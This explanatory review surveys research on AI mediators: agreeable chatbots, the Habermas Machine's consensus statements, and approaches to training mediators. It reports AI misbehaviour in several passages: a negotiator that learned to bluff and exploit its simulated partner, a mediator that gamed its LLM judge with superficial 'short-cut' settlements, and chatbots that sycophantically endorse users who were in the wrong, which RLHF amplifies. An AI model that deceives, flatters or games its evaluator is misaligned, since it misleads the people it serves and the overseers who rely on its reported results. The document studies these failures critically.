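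However, the AI was too agreeable. It affirmed the student, such as by saying that a preference was reasonable, in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Some students complained that it was "too positive". On average, students rated the three issues in the dispute as slightly more important after talking to the AI (by 0.20 points) and less important after talking to a human (by 0.36 points).

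Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign that the AI's users were becoming entrenched. This is plausible, because a person who has just heard that all their wishes are reasonable may be less willing to give any of them up. But a higher rating can also mean that someone understands their own interests better. A student who realises during the conversation that quiet hours matter a lot to her can use that in a trade. Trade-offs depend more on how each person ranks the issues than on the average rating, and the published averages don't show whether those rankings changed.

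For a second study, Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions so that the program had to limit its praise, challenge vague answers, ask what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently, and test whether the student's hopes were realistic. The module that checks each message before sending it also became stricter. It had rejected 2.6% of messages in the first study and now intervened in 22.2%. Affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human level.

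The 22 new students' confidence about negotiating rose from 3.68 to 4.41. Their trust in the mediator rose from 3.00 to 3.41, but unlike the rise in the first study, this was not significant. People may trust a mediator less when it pushes back, or the sample may have been too small to detect the change. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the students' issue ratings fell this time, so it is unknown whether less praise made anyone more flexible. The second study also had no human mediators and didn't randomly assign students to the old and new versions.

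None of the 60 students went on to negotiate. They reported feeling prepared, but a person can feel prepared and still lose their temper once talks begin. Bergen and Kraus list the actual negotiation as the next thing to study, and they intend the program to support human mediators rather than replace them.

As of December 2026, there still seems to be no published trial that compares an LLM with trained mediators in a live dispute between two people. The Bergen and Kraus experiment included trained mediators but only one party to the dispute, while the mediators in Hale and Gratch's live dispute were all novices.

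### The Habermas Machine

A much larger set of experiments involves people who disagree about politics. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who by their account held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants write to the machine and never to each other, much as parties in a mediation caucus each speak privately with the mediator.

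A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. An LLM drafts 16 candidate statements on behalf of the whole group.
3. A reward model, trained to predict people's approval, estimates how each member would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines these predicted rankings and selects a winner.
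4. The machine repeats this process to produce several winners. The members rank those themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. Each member writes a critique of the chosen statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.
6. Finally, everyone chooses between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The reward model gives each candidate a number *r* for each person, based on what that person wrote. The probability that the person prefers statement *a* to statement *b* is then

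1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%, and if *a* is one point ahead, it is about 73%. The developers fitted the model to thousands of real rankings. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that this simulated election contributed most to the machine's high approval. Mediator.ai chooses among its drafts in a similar way.

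To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers asked one volunteer in each of 75 groups to mediate, with instructions and a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the person's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The machine's advantage over these amateurs was modest, and its speed may matter more in practice, since it took seconds to write a statement and the volunteers took several minutes.

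The critiques clearly helped. In three large samples, participants preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements took account of the critiques and others ignored them. Participants ranked the ones that used the critiques higher. This is some of the best evidence that an AI system can use people's objections to produce a proposal they like better. That is only part of what Cox means by dialogical reasoning, because the members could not answer one another's objections.

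Members' own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of the question and the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average after the discussions, and in one sample the share of unanimous groups grew from 22.8% to 38.6%. When 372 other participants only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change.

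So the group statement seems to have an effect that an exchange of opinions does not, but it may not have to come from a machine. In the rounds where the volunteer's statement beat the machine's, opinions converged by a similar amount. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the private, caucus-style procedure could be responsible, whoever writes the text.

They repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions. On five of nine questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, for example, while views on Brexit did not move. The sessions had no expert testimony or fact-finding, which real citizens' assemblies usually include.

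The surveys came straight after the discussions, so they can't show how long the changes lasted. *Beyond argumentation* tested a different kind of AI conversation about politics and found in a follow-up a month later that the effects had only partly persisted. It also found some change in behaviour as well as opinion, since participants with extreme views gave more money to causes associated with the other party.

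### What happens to the minority

The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs, so a statement can win by pleasing three people out of five. Suppose three members rank statement A first, B second and C last, while the other two rank C first, B second and A last. A beats each of the others by three votes to two and wins, even though two members like it least and nobody ranks B last.

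*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that minorities should be guaranteed influence in every deliberation. It proposes choosing an option from the *proportional veto core*, which roughly means that any share of the group can block the same share of the options. In the example, the two members could block A and the three could block C, which leaves B. A mediator would probably have looked for B too, because either side can walk out of a mediation.

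In practice, minority opinions had more influence on the machine's statements than this example might suggest. Tessler and colleagues turned every opinion and group statement into an embedding and measured its position on a line running from "I disagree" to "I agree". They then worked out what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first draft favoured the majority and so gave the minority more to criticise.

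This is reassuring on average, but it is no guarantee for any particular group. The measure is also rather crude, because a statement can be in the right place between yes and no and still leave out the minority's reason, which may be what they cared about most. Outside readers compared the machine's statements with the volunteers' and found no reliable difference in whether they included the minority's view.

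Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. That could mean that the majority had better arguments or that people gave in to the larger group, and these figures are consistent with both. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to shift that way, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

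Another problem raised in the 2026 paper is that a reward model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. Their predicted votes would count as much as anyone else's but would be wrong more often. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions so that they can correct them. This would also be valuable in mediation, where one party is often much better with words than the other.

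### Agreement as a target

The philosopher Alessandro Volpe thinks consensus may be the wrong goal for the machine. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about a consensus generator, including what kind of agreement it produces and whose moral views it takes in. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around the goal of consensus. Optimising for consensus may then conflict with *communicative autonomy*, roughly people's freedom to work out their own position by giving and answering reasons. On this view, people can deliberate carefully and still disagree, and approving a well-written paragraph may not count as deliberation.

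A related criticism, published in Communications of the ACM in 2024, was that disagreement and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values, and that mutual respect requires people to deal with each other directly. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examined the idea of democracy built into the system. According to Zaghouani's summary of the work, anyone who chooses what to optimise and how to combine preferences is already taking a view of what deliberation is for.

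Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* goes further and objects that the designers built the system to move people towards agreement and then counted convergence as success. This is right about endorsement, since the designers trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, and high endorsement mainly shows that the training worked. But they measured changes in people's own opinions separately and could have found none, as happened when people only read each other's views. The objection that convergence isn't necessarily good still stands.

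Tessler and colleagues had answered a general version of this criticism before Volpe's article. They wrote in 2024 that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". The 2026 paper, which they first presented in April 2025, adds that common ground consists of things people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and differs on another, which would give them an agenda for the next discussion. The paper also describes the machine's texts as proposals that people can criticise, change or reject.

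This answers part of Volpe's objection. A good summary of a disagreement is useful, and mediators often write them. But nothing in the machine's design requires it to name a disagreement, and it will leave one out whenever the reward model predicts that people would prefer a statement without it. The reply also makes the headline results harder to interpret. If people can endorse a statement because it describes their differences fairly, a high endorsement score isn't evidence that they agree about the issue.

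Zaghouani proposes changing what the system optimises. Each candidate statement would get the score

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement represents each cluster of opinions, diversity measures how well it represents the smaller clusters, and erasure measures how much important criticism it omits. Participants could trace each clause to the contributions behind it and challenge any clause that misrepresented them. Before the discussion, organisers and participants' representatives would agree on limits for the four weights. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it still selects a statement by maximising a number. It does more to address the loss of minority views than the complaint that people should be talking to each other.

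### A statement is not a settlement

Marta and Joe could both endorse the sentence "We want a home where people can study and also see their friends" without giving anything up or settling who gets the living room on Tuesday. A reward model would still score the sentence highly, and it might even improve the mood in the flat.

The people who used the Habermas Machine were in a similar position. Their voting age, taxes or asylum claims didn't depend on which statement won, and groups faced no consequences for failing to agree. In a dispute, an agreement usually commits each party to doing something it would rather not do, and people may concede much less readily on a refund than on the wording of a paragraph. The jersey sellers had only a few dollars at stake, but more than half of their disputes still broke down.

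Stakes also give people a reason to misrepresent what they want. According to the 2026 paper, the machine treats opinions as sincere, and people who used it repeatedly might learn to manipulate it. This risk is one reason to use rankings, because a system that weighed how strongly people felt would reward exaggeration. Rankings work less well for two people, however. If Marta prefers one draft and Joe another, the vote is a tie. A mediator would then have to find out how much each of them cares, or look for a third draft.

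The missing personal contact may also matter more in a dispute. Marta and Joe will meet in the kitchen the next morning, unlike citizens who discuss the retirement age for an hour and will probably never meet again. Tessler and colleagues note that conflict resolution may depend on trust and empathy, which people can't easily build if they only write to a machine. They also point out that a proposal everyone supports in principle can fail if the people who have to carry it out don't trust each other. They say it is an open question whether participants would still act in good faith with real political stakes.

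They think such a system would most likely be used early in a negotiation, with existing methods used to work out the details of high-stakes agreements. That would suit Marta and Joe. A useful first statement might record that both accept strict quiet before exams but disagree about ordinary weeknights. They would then have a much smaller disagreement left to settle.

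## How a machine could learn to mediate

Most of the AI mediators in these experiments were general-purpose LLMs that had written instructions but no training in mediation. Cox thought computers would need suitable learning environments to learn the creative side of conflict resolution, but he described these environments mainly as a source of shared interests. He suggested that an AI that worked in many human languages, and with living systems such as farms, might come to value what people value. He didn't say what the AI should practise on or who should correct its mistakes, both of which researchers who train negotiators have had to decide.

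### Two trained negotiators

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two parties divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each party had private values for the items, adding up to ten points for the whole collection, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers paid people to hold 5,808 of these negotiations and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

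They then used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to make outputs that earned higher rewards more likely. Two copies of the model negotiated for points. When both copies learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language. This isn't very surprising, since the points depended only on who got which items, so a private code would have worked as well as English.

Lewis and colleagues corrected the drift by letting only one copy learn and keeping its partner fixed as an imitation of human negotiators. They also gave the learning copy one update on the human conversations after every four updates aimed at scoring points. They separately improved the model by having it draft ten possible messages, simulate how the conversation might continue after each, and send the one with the best expected score.

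The version with both reinforcement learning and planning beat the fixed imitation model by 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal with it 94% of the time, but its results with people were quite different.

| Version | Its score | Human partner's score | Together | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 67.3% |
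| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 57.2% |

The last version beat its human partners, but it scored no better than the model that only imitated people, and its partners lost 1.6 points. It tended to repeat the same demand in new words. The imitation model usually gave in, but people often chose to walk away with nothing. In some conversations it also bluffed, without being programmed to, by asking for an item that was worthless to it and then giving it up as if making a concession.

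In 2022 researchers at Meta reported in the journal *Science* on CICERO, which played the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. CICERO had three parts:

1. A planner predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation, and chose CICERO's moves. It had practised against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play.
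2. A dialogue model, trained on messages from about 40,000 online games, wrote messages to fit the moves that the planner intended for CICERO and hoped for from the other player.
3. Filters removed messages that made no sense or didn't fit the plan.

In 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. Its planner was separate from the part that wrote its messages, so pursuing victory didn't corrupt its language. A mediator could be built the same way, but its planner would need a goal. It isn't obvious what the program should measure in a quarrel about a living room, where nothing corresponds to the territory that players compete for in Diplomacy.

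### Imitating mediators

A developer who wanted to train a mediator today could combine four methods:

- **Imitation:** collect conversations that include a mediator, and train an LLM to write what the mediator wrote next.
- **Approval:** ask disputants to rate the mediator's messages, and train the LLM to write messages that score well.
- **Outcomes:** let the mediation finish, and reward the LLM if the parties settle.
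- **Simulated practice:** have other LLMs play the parties, to produce enough conversations for the other methods.

*CC-Mediation* has the clearest recent results on imitation. It trained three small LLMs on 1,503 mediated conversations between people from different cultures and tested them on another 158. After every message, the LLM had to decide whether to speak and, if so, what to say. Another LLM scored these replies from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the paper's mediation guidelines.

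| Model | Spoke at the right moment, before and after training | Content score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% → 98.1% | 2.88 → 4.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0% → 96.9% | 2.62 → 4.26 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3% → 91.8% | 2.28 → 2.87 |

The right moment was always one of six turns, so random guessing would have been correct about 17% of the time. Most untrained models did little better because they tended to pick an early turn regardless of what the disputants had said.

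The improvement in timing is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini played both disputants in these conversations. It chatted about neutral topics until the researchers told it, at a random turn, to start a conflict, and they counted that turn as the right moment to intervene. The trained models therefore learned to notice when GPT-4o-mini had been told to argue. Real quarrels often build up over weeks, and good mediators might disagree about when to speak.

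With untrained Gemma, messages that the scoring counted as too early were followed by better attitudes than messages at the right moment. The researchers reasonably explain that the instruction to argue had not yet arrived, so these conversations never turned into conflicts. But a human mediator who stops a quarrel before it starts has done well, and this training would have treated that as a mistake.

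The evidence that training improved the content of what the models said is stronger for the two larger models, Llama and Gemma. When the researchers compared only the conversations where the model had spoken at the right moment both before and after training, Llama's score still rose from 2.90 to 4.69 and Gemma's from 3.06 to 4.21, while Phi's didn't change detectably.

Some of this skill may have been in the models already. The researchers could identify a speaker's attitude to cultural difference from the models' internal activity about 95% of the time, even when the models had no guidelines. This signal weakened as the models wrote their replies. The researchers conclude that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it. I'm more cautious, because recognising that someone is defensive is easier than knowing what to say to them.

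A model trained by imitation also picks up its teacher's limitations. If GPT-4o-mini never asks an awkward question, its students probably won't either.

### Why approval is a poor teacher

The second method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which is how developers make most chatbots pleasant to use. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give answers with high predicted approval. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a mediator on the approval of people in a dispute. The Habermas Machine comes closest, but its reward model learned from people ranking statements about politics.

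We have good evidence, though, about what people approve of when they talk to an AI about a conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 LLMs on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had agreed that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the LLMs took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

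In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, participants got a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In two of the experiments, they imagined being one of the people from the forum. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows how the endorsing reply changed participants' answers compared with the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
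|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repair included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those the AI had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had endorsed. But participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the AI more when it agreed with them, and some called it objective or fair.

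These experiments had no neutral condition, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as support. The experiments therefore don't show how endorsement compares with no advice, and some of the difference could come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict had established who was right, so people may sometimes have been justified in being less willing to apologise. The ratings matter more for training, because people preferred the replies that made them less willing to make peace. An AI trained on those ratings would learn to give more of these replies.

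Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a mild preference becomes a strong habit. Suppose an LLM initially agrees with a complaint half the time and challenges it half the time. Raters prefer the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A reward model fitted to these ratings will score agreeable answers about 0.4 higher. If every agreeable answer has the same score, and so does every challenging one, the result of idealised training is

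odds of agreeing afterwards = odds before × e^(β × difference in score)

Here *β* measures how strongly the training favours reward over keeping the model close to its original behaviour. When β is 1, the model ends up agreeing 60% of the time, as the raters would like. When β is 5, the odds of agreement are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the model agrees 88% of the time, which is more than any rater asked for.

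Choosing among drafts has a similar effect without further training. If a program writes many replies and sends the one with the highest predicted approval, it will send agreeable replies more often than if it chose at random. The effect is small when the model rarely agrees, because few of the drafts will be agreeable.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. This wouldn't fix a model that was too agreeable before training. They were also mainly concerned with false beliefs, where a wrong answer can be identified, but nobody can look up whether Marta or Joe is right about the living room.

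The problem is worse in mediation because the program has two people to please. Suppose it tells Marta in private that anyone would want silence before an exam, then tells Joe that he has every right to see his friends at home. Both statements are reasonable, and both flatmates might give the conversation five stars. But each would then be more certain of being right and less willing to give way, which would make a settlement harder.

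One could instead have both flatmates rate the same message and reward the program for the lower of the two ratings. That would discourage it from taking sides, though it might teach the program to write bland messages that neither of them minds. Asking them again a month later would be better still. (Training isn't the only place to tackle the problem, as Bergen and Kraus showed when they cut their program's excessive praise by rewriting its instructions.)

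### Rewarding a settlement

A program can be trained to mediate by rewarding it for results, so that it gains nothing from flattering both sides if they still don't agree. *ProMediConv* describes the most direct recent attempt to do this. Its system, ProMediAgent, separates planning from writing, as CICERO did. A small planner chooses one of 11 strategies, such as asking a party to take the other's perspective, and an LLM called Qwen2.5-7B writes the message.

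The training went as follows:

1. The researchers collected 972 Chinese cases from published books on mediation. LLMs rebuilt them as conversations, and the planner learned to choose the strategy that the mediator had used at each point.
2. LLMs then played the parties, using a description of each party's identity, situation and claims. The planner practised with them for 1,000 conversations.
3. After each step, another LLM judged whether the dispute had become worse, stayed the same, improved or reached an explicit resolution. The researchers turned several of these judgments into an average score, which served as the reward.

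The researchers also measured how far the parties' attitudes moved on a scale of four ordered states, adapted from a psychological model of how people change. A value of 1 means the parties moved forward one state on average.

| How the strategies were chosen | Disputes resolved | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.7% | 0.77 |
| Untrained planner | 68.9% | 0.80 |
| Planner after imitation | 76.9% | 0.97 |
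| Planner after imitation and reward | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Training clearly helped by the measure used. But choosing strategies at random already resolved two thirds of the disputes, so the simulated parties can't have been very hard to satisfy. A mediation could fail only by reaching the 20-turn limit. Because no party could walk out, the planner was not penalized for pushing too hard. The LLM that assigned rewards during training also judged which disputes were resolved in the test, so the test was not independent of the training.

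The last column is concerning. Imitation moved the parties' attitudes noticeably, but the reward stage added almost 14 percentage points to the resolution rate while barely changing attitudes. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B that received feedback from another AI produced a larger attitude change, 1.09, although it resolved only 76.7% of its disputes.

The researchers read the conversations and found one cause, which they call *short-cut resolution*. The mediator got the parties to a superficial agreement before it had dealt with all their claims, and the LLM judge accepted it. The judge might also accept a vague promise between Marta and Joe to respect each other's needs.

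The measure of attitudes is a useful check because the planner wasn't trained on it. For conversations mediated by another model, Qwen2.5-14B, its scores correlated fairly well (0.74) with the verdicts of eight experienced human mediators. If developers rewarded the planner for scoring well on it, though, the planner might learn to draw out polite sentences instead of real changes of mind. *CC-Mediation* acknowledges that its own measures have the same limitation, since a person may express acceptance just to save face or avoid an argument.

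Developers could avoid an LLM judge by rewarding the points that each party earns from the final deal, but they would have to decide whether to base those points on the party's priorities before or after the conversation. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch asked people to state their priorities again after the jersey dispute. The new rankings correlated at only 0.58 with the original ones. Some people may have answered carelessly, and others may have forgotten what they said. But if the conversation changed what some of them cared about, as Cox would expect, a mediator rewarded for satisfying their original priorities would be working towards a deal they no longer wanted.

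### Practising on simulated people

Reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than volunteers can supply, so researchers use simulated parties. *Deal or No Deal?* remains the best warning of the risk. Its model reached agreement 94% of the time with the simulated partner it practised on, but only 57% of the time with real people. The simulation had left out people's willingness to lose money rather than give in to a bully, and the model had learned to exploit that omission.

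No one seems to have published the same comparison for a trained mediator. ProMediAgent has been trained and tested only with simulated parties, whose behaviour can differ from people's in ways that depend on the model playing them. Using several LLMs as the parties would stop a mediator from specialising in one of them, but it wouldn't correct for a weakness they all share.

Better practice environments already exist, but researchers have used them for other purposes. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) presents AgentMediation, which simulates mediations based on real civil disputes so that legal researchers can vary one factor at a time. Its creators suggest it as a foundation for building mediators. The SoCRATES benchmark could also be used for practice, since it includes hot-tempered people, three-sided disputes and parties who can walk away.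 Yun and colleagues also score each of the mediator's messages by how much closer the parties are to agreement five turns later. Used as a reward, this score would show which messages helped, not only whether the whole conversation succeeded. But it would also favour quick agreement over a question whose benefit comes an hour later.

### The shortage of real cases

CICERO could learn from 40,000 games because people had played them on a website that kept the messages. Mediators, however, promise confidentiality, and parties speak openly because nobody can use what they say against them later. A recording would weaken that promise even if a developer removed the names. Joe might not admit that quiet hours hardly matter to him if he knew that a company would keep the conversation, so recording more mediations could also produce worse training data.

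Researchers have found substitutes, but each lacks something. The KODIS collection has thousands of real people arguing about the basketball jersey, but no mediators, and Hale and Gratch had to write the mediator's instructions themselves. In CC-Mediation, GPT-4o-mini plays every mediator. The Chinese casebooks record real disputes, mostly between neighbours, family members, or workers and employers, but an LLM rebuilt the dialogue from the written accounts. In the researchers' own checks, people rated the reconstructions' faithfulness at about 9 out of 10.

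Books that teach mediation probably favour cases that ended well, so a model trained on them would see few examples of a mediator making things worse. The model would also learn a particular style of mediation, which its developer would be choosing, perhaps without realising it. In one case, the mediator tells a young couple that there is no need to dwell on who is right. In others, the mediator cites regulations or asks a party's friend to help. A facilitative mediator from the United States might consider some of this too directive.

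Role-play could supply more conversations, but it leaves out much of what makes a conflict hard. The jersey buyer and seller had no history and would never meet again. Marta and Joe have had a month of slammed doors, and they will see each other at breakfast on Friday whatever they agree on Thursday. Because role-players don't have to keep their promises, a mediator can't learn from them which promises will last.

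### How people learn the job

Human mediators start with role-play too. Basic courses in the United States often last about 40 hours, and trainees spend many of them mediating invented disputes while classmates play the parties. They then usually watch experienced mediators handle real cases, and mediate some themselves alongside someone who can step in. This is compatible with confidentiality because the parties know a trainee is present and the trainee has to keep their secrets.

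Simulated parties and imitation are rough machine equivalents of the first two stages. In the third, a beginner works on a real dispute and an expert takes over before a mistake does much harm. This stage has no known published equivalent for AI mediators.

Human trainees also get more detailed feedback than ProMediAgent's planner, which received a number. After a bad role-play, a trainer can ask why the trainee proposed a deal so early, and the classmate who played Joe can say that he stopped listening when she took Marta's side. Trainees start with decades of experience of quarrels, including their own, so 40 hours can be enough to teach them a method. An LLM has read about more quarrels than any person has, but it has no experience of living with someone after one.

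Human mediators may never find out whether an agreement lasted, so they can go on for years with a habit that leads people to sign agreements they later regret. A program could do better if its developers contacted the parties afterward, because it could learn from the outcomes of thousands of cases instead of the few that a mediator happens to hear about.

### What a better training environment would contain

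The failures in these studies suggest what to build. The table lists the main requirements, with the closest attempt at each.

| Requirement | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| Parties who walk away if pushed too hard | Used to train a negotiator in *Deal or No Deal?*, but the simulated partner gave in too easily; used to test mediators in SoCRATES |
| Parties with different tempers and cultures | Used to test mediators in SoCRATES, not to train them |
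| Freedom to agree on terms that nobody listed | Possible in ProMediConv's open conversations, but the reward doesn't specifically favour new options |
| A final test by a different judge from the one used in training | ProMediConv's measure of attitudes is a partial example |
| Practice with people as well as LLMs | Lewis and colleagues tested their negotiator on people but trained it on simulated conversations |
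| Ratings from both parties, used as a reward | Only proposed |
| Real disputes, with consent and a human mediator in charge | Only proposed |
| A reward that depends on whether the agreement lasted | Only proposed |

Developers could start on the last three with small disputes that people would otherwise leave unresolved, such as flatmates' arguments over chores. Both parties would agree to be recorded. The program would suggest each message to a human mediator, who could send, change or reject it, and the corrections would become training data. After a month, the developers would ask each flatmate separately whether the agreement had held and whether they would make it again.

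This would be slow and expensive. A month's wait for each reward rules out the thousands of trials that reinforcement learning often uses, so the mediator would still have to do most of its practice in simulation. The real cases would be most useful for finding out where the simulation is wrong. If real flatmates kept abandoning agreements that simulated ones had praised, the developers could change the simulation before training the mediator further.

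## Understanding the disputants' world

Before developers can correct a simulation, they have to know why the real flatmates behaved as they did, and a record of what happened may not explain it. Marta put a note on the fridge, and Joe took it as an insult. Some families leave each other notes all day, while in others people write notes only after they have stopped speaking. A mediator who doesn't know which kind of family Joe grew up in could misunderstand the quarrel even after reading the note.

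Cox therefore wanted machines to draw on ethnography, in which researchers live among people to learn how they see things, and on research that interprets meaning within communities. He cites the philosophers Charles Taylor, Brian Fay and Alasdair MacIntyre in support.

### What makes an apology an apology

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), Taylor criticises political scientists for trying to work only from *brute data*, meaning facts that nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation. A researcher can record that someone voted, ask about that person's beliefs in a questionnaire, and look for correlations. Taylor objects that this takes for granted what voting is. Marking a piece of paper and dropping it in a box counts as a vote only where people distinguish a free choice from a forced one and treat the total as a decision. Taylor calls such shared distinctions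 *intersubjective meanings*. They are part of the practice of voting, as the rules of chess are part of chess, so a survey of individual opinions won't find them.

Taylor's main example is negotiation. English speakers talk of entering negotiations, breaking them off, and bargaining in good or bad faith, and these phrases all assume separate parties who choose to deal with each other. Taylor contrasts this with a simplified picture of a traditional Japanese village that highly valued unanimous decisions. The villagers discussed their differences and adjusted to one another, but they would have considered their consensus shattered if two sides had openly pursued opposing aims, each pressing for the best terms. A mediator who began by asking each household for its position would have created the situation the villagers wanted to avoid.

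An apology works in a similar way. In the basketball jersey dispute, it was one item on a list. A program that looked for an apology by searching for the word "sorry" could also pick up what people say at funerals, where they aren't admitting fault. One community may require an admission of fault, and another a gift or a visit with an older relative, so two people can agree that one of them will apologise and then disagree about whether it happened.

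Taylor admits that an interpretation can't be conclusively proved. To defend one reading of an act, a researcher can only point to readings of other acts, and someone who doesn't share the underlying understanding may never be convinced. A mediator can test a reading more easily than a historian can, because the people concerned are present and can object. Their answers won't always show whether the reading is right, since people may be unaware of distinctions they rely on every day.

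Fay's 1975 book *Social Theory and Political Practice* explains the interpretive approach and then criticises it for treating conflict too much as a failure of communication. A landlord and a tenant can understand each other perfectly and still both want the same £200. MacIntyre argues that a practice has rewards of its own. In *After Virtue*, he describes a child who plays chess for sweets and so has every reason to cheat, until she starts to care about playing well. Similarly, a mediation program rewarded for producing settlements, however superficial, can earn its reward without mediating well.

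### Exporting a method or drawing one out

Trainers who taught mediation abroad ran into Taylor's problem in practice. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Is Cross-Cultural Conflict Resolution Education Collaborative Enough?*, John Paul Lederach's 1995 book *Preparing for Peace* criticised such training as too prescriptive and biased towards Western values. In *prescriptive* training, an expert presents a model of mediation, demonstrates it, and corrects the participants as they practise it in role-plays. Lederach proposed *elicitive* training, which starts from what people already do. Loode (2011), in *Navigating the Unchartered Waters of Cross-Cultural Conflict Resolution Education*, gives the sequence:

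1. Participants discuss real conflicts in small groups and describe what people in their community do about them.
2. They develop their own terms and categories for these activities.
3. They judge what works and what doesn't, and adapt it.
4. They try out the result in simulations, and later in real conflicts.

Loode learned the value of this in a workshop with senior members of several Aboriginal organisations in Australia. The group had brainstormed answers to a shared problem. Each person was then supposed to write down the five most important answers, and a computer would combine the choices into a ranking. When Loode introduced this step as "voting", the room went silent. One participant explained that the word stood for a white man's process and centuries of oppression, and that it clashed with their own way of deciding by consensus.

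When the facilitators asked how consensus should work, the participants chose to drop the secret ballot, state their choices aloud and discuss them. They then entered the choices into the software, which still calculated a weighted ranking, but they now treated the ranking as a summary of their discussion instead of a verdict. They discussed it and agreed that it reflected their consensus. Loode could have avoided the word "voting", but an outsider can't know every such word in advance, and Loode thinks it is more useful to invite objections and let the group change the process.

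An elicitive approach has weaknesses too. Loode has found more than once that people who give up their time for a workshop expect to learn something new, which a facilitator who only asks questions can't offer them. Local custom can also favour whoever already has power. If the elders say that young women don't speak in disputes, a mediator who adopts local practice will silence those women. Loode therefore combines the two approaches, offering outside methods as suggestions that participants can criticise.

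Most of the AI mediators tested so far are prescriptive in Lederach's sense. Their developers wrote the phases or strategies into the instructions, and the disputants had no chance to say whether the procedure made sense to them.

### Recognising how people see a cultural difference

*CC-Mediation* (September 2026) tests whether LLMs can adapt to how a speaker sees a cultural difference. It uses Milton Bennett's Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity, which has six stages. In the first three, people judge other cultures by their own, and the mediator needs to respond differently at each stage.

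| Stage | How the speaker sees the difference | What the mediator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Doesn't notice that culture plays a part | Raise it gently, in a way that arouses curiosity |
| Defense | Sees a threat, with "us" against "them" | Emphasise shared concerns and avoid direct comparisons |
| Minimization | Thinks everyone is really the same | Show speakers that their own common sense is particular to their group |

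In the later stages, people accept the other culture as equally valid (Acceptance), learn to argue from within it (Adaptation), and finally move easily between several cultures (Integration). A mediator's response that suits one stage can backfire at another. For example, asking what two people have in common may calm someone who sees the other culture as a threat, but it reinforces the belief of someone who already thinks everybody is the same.

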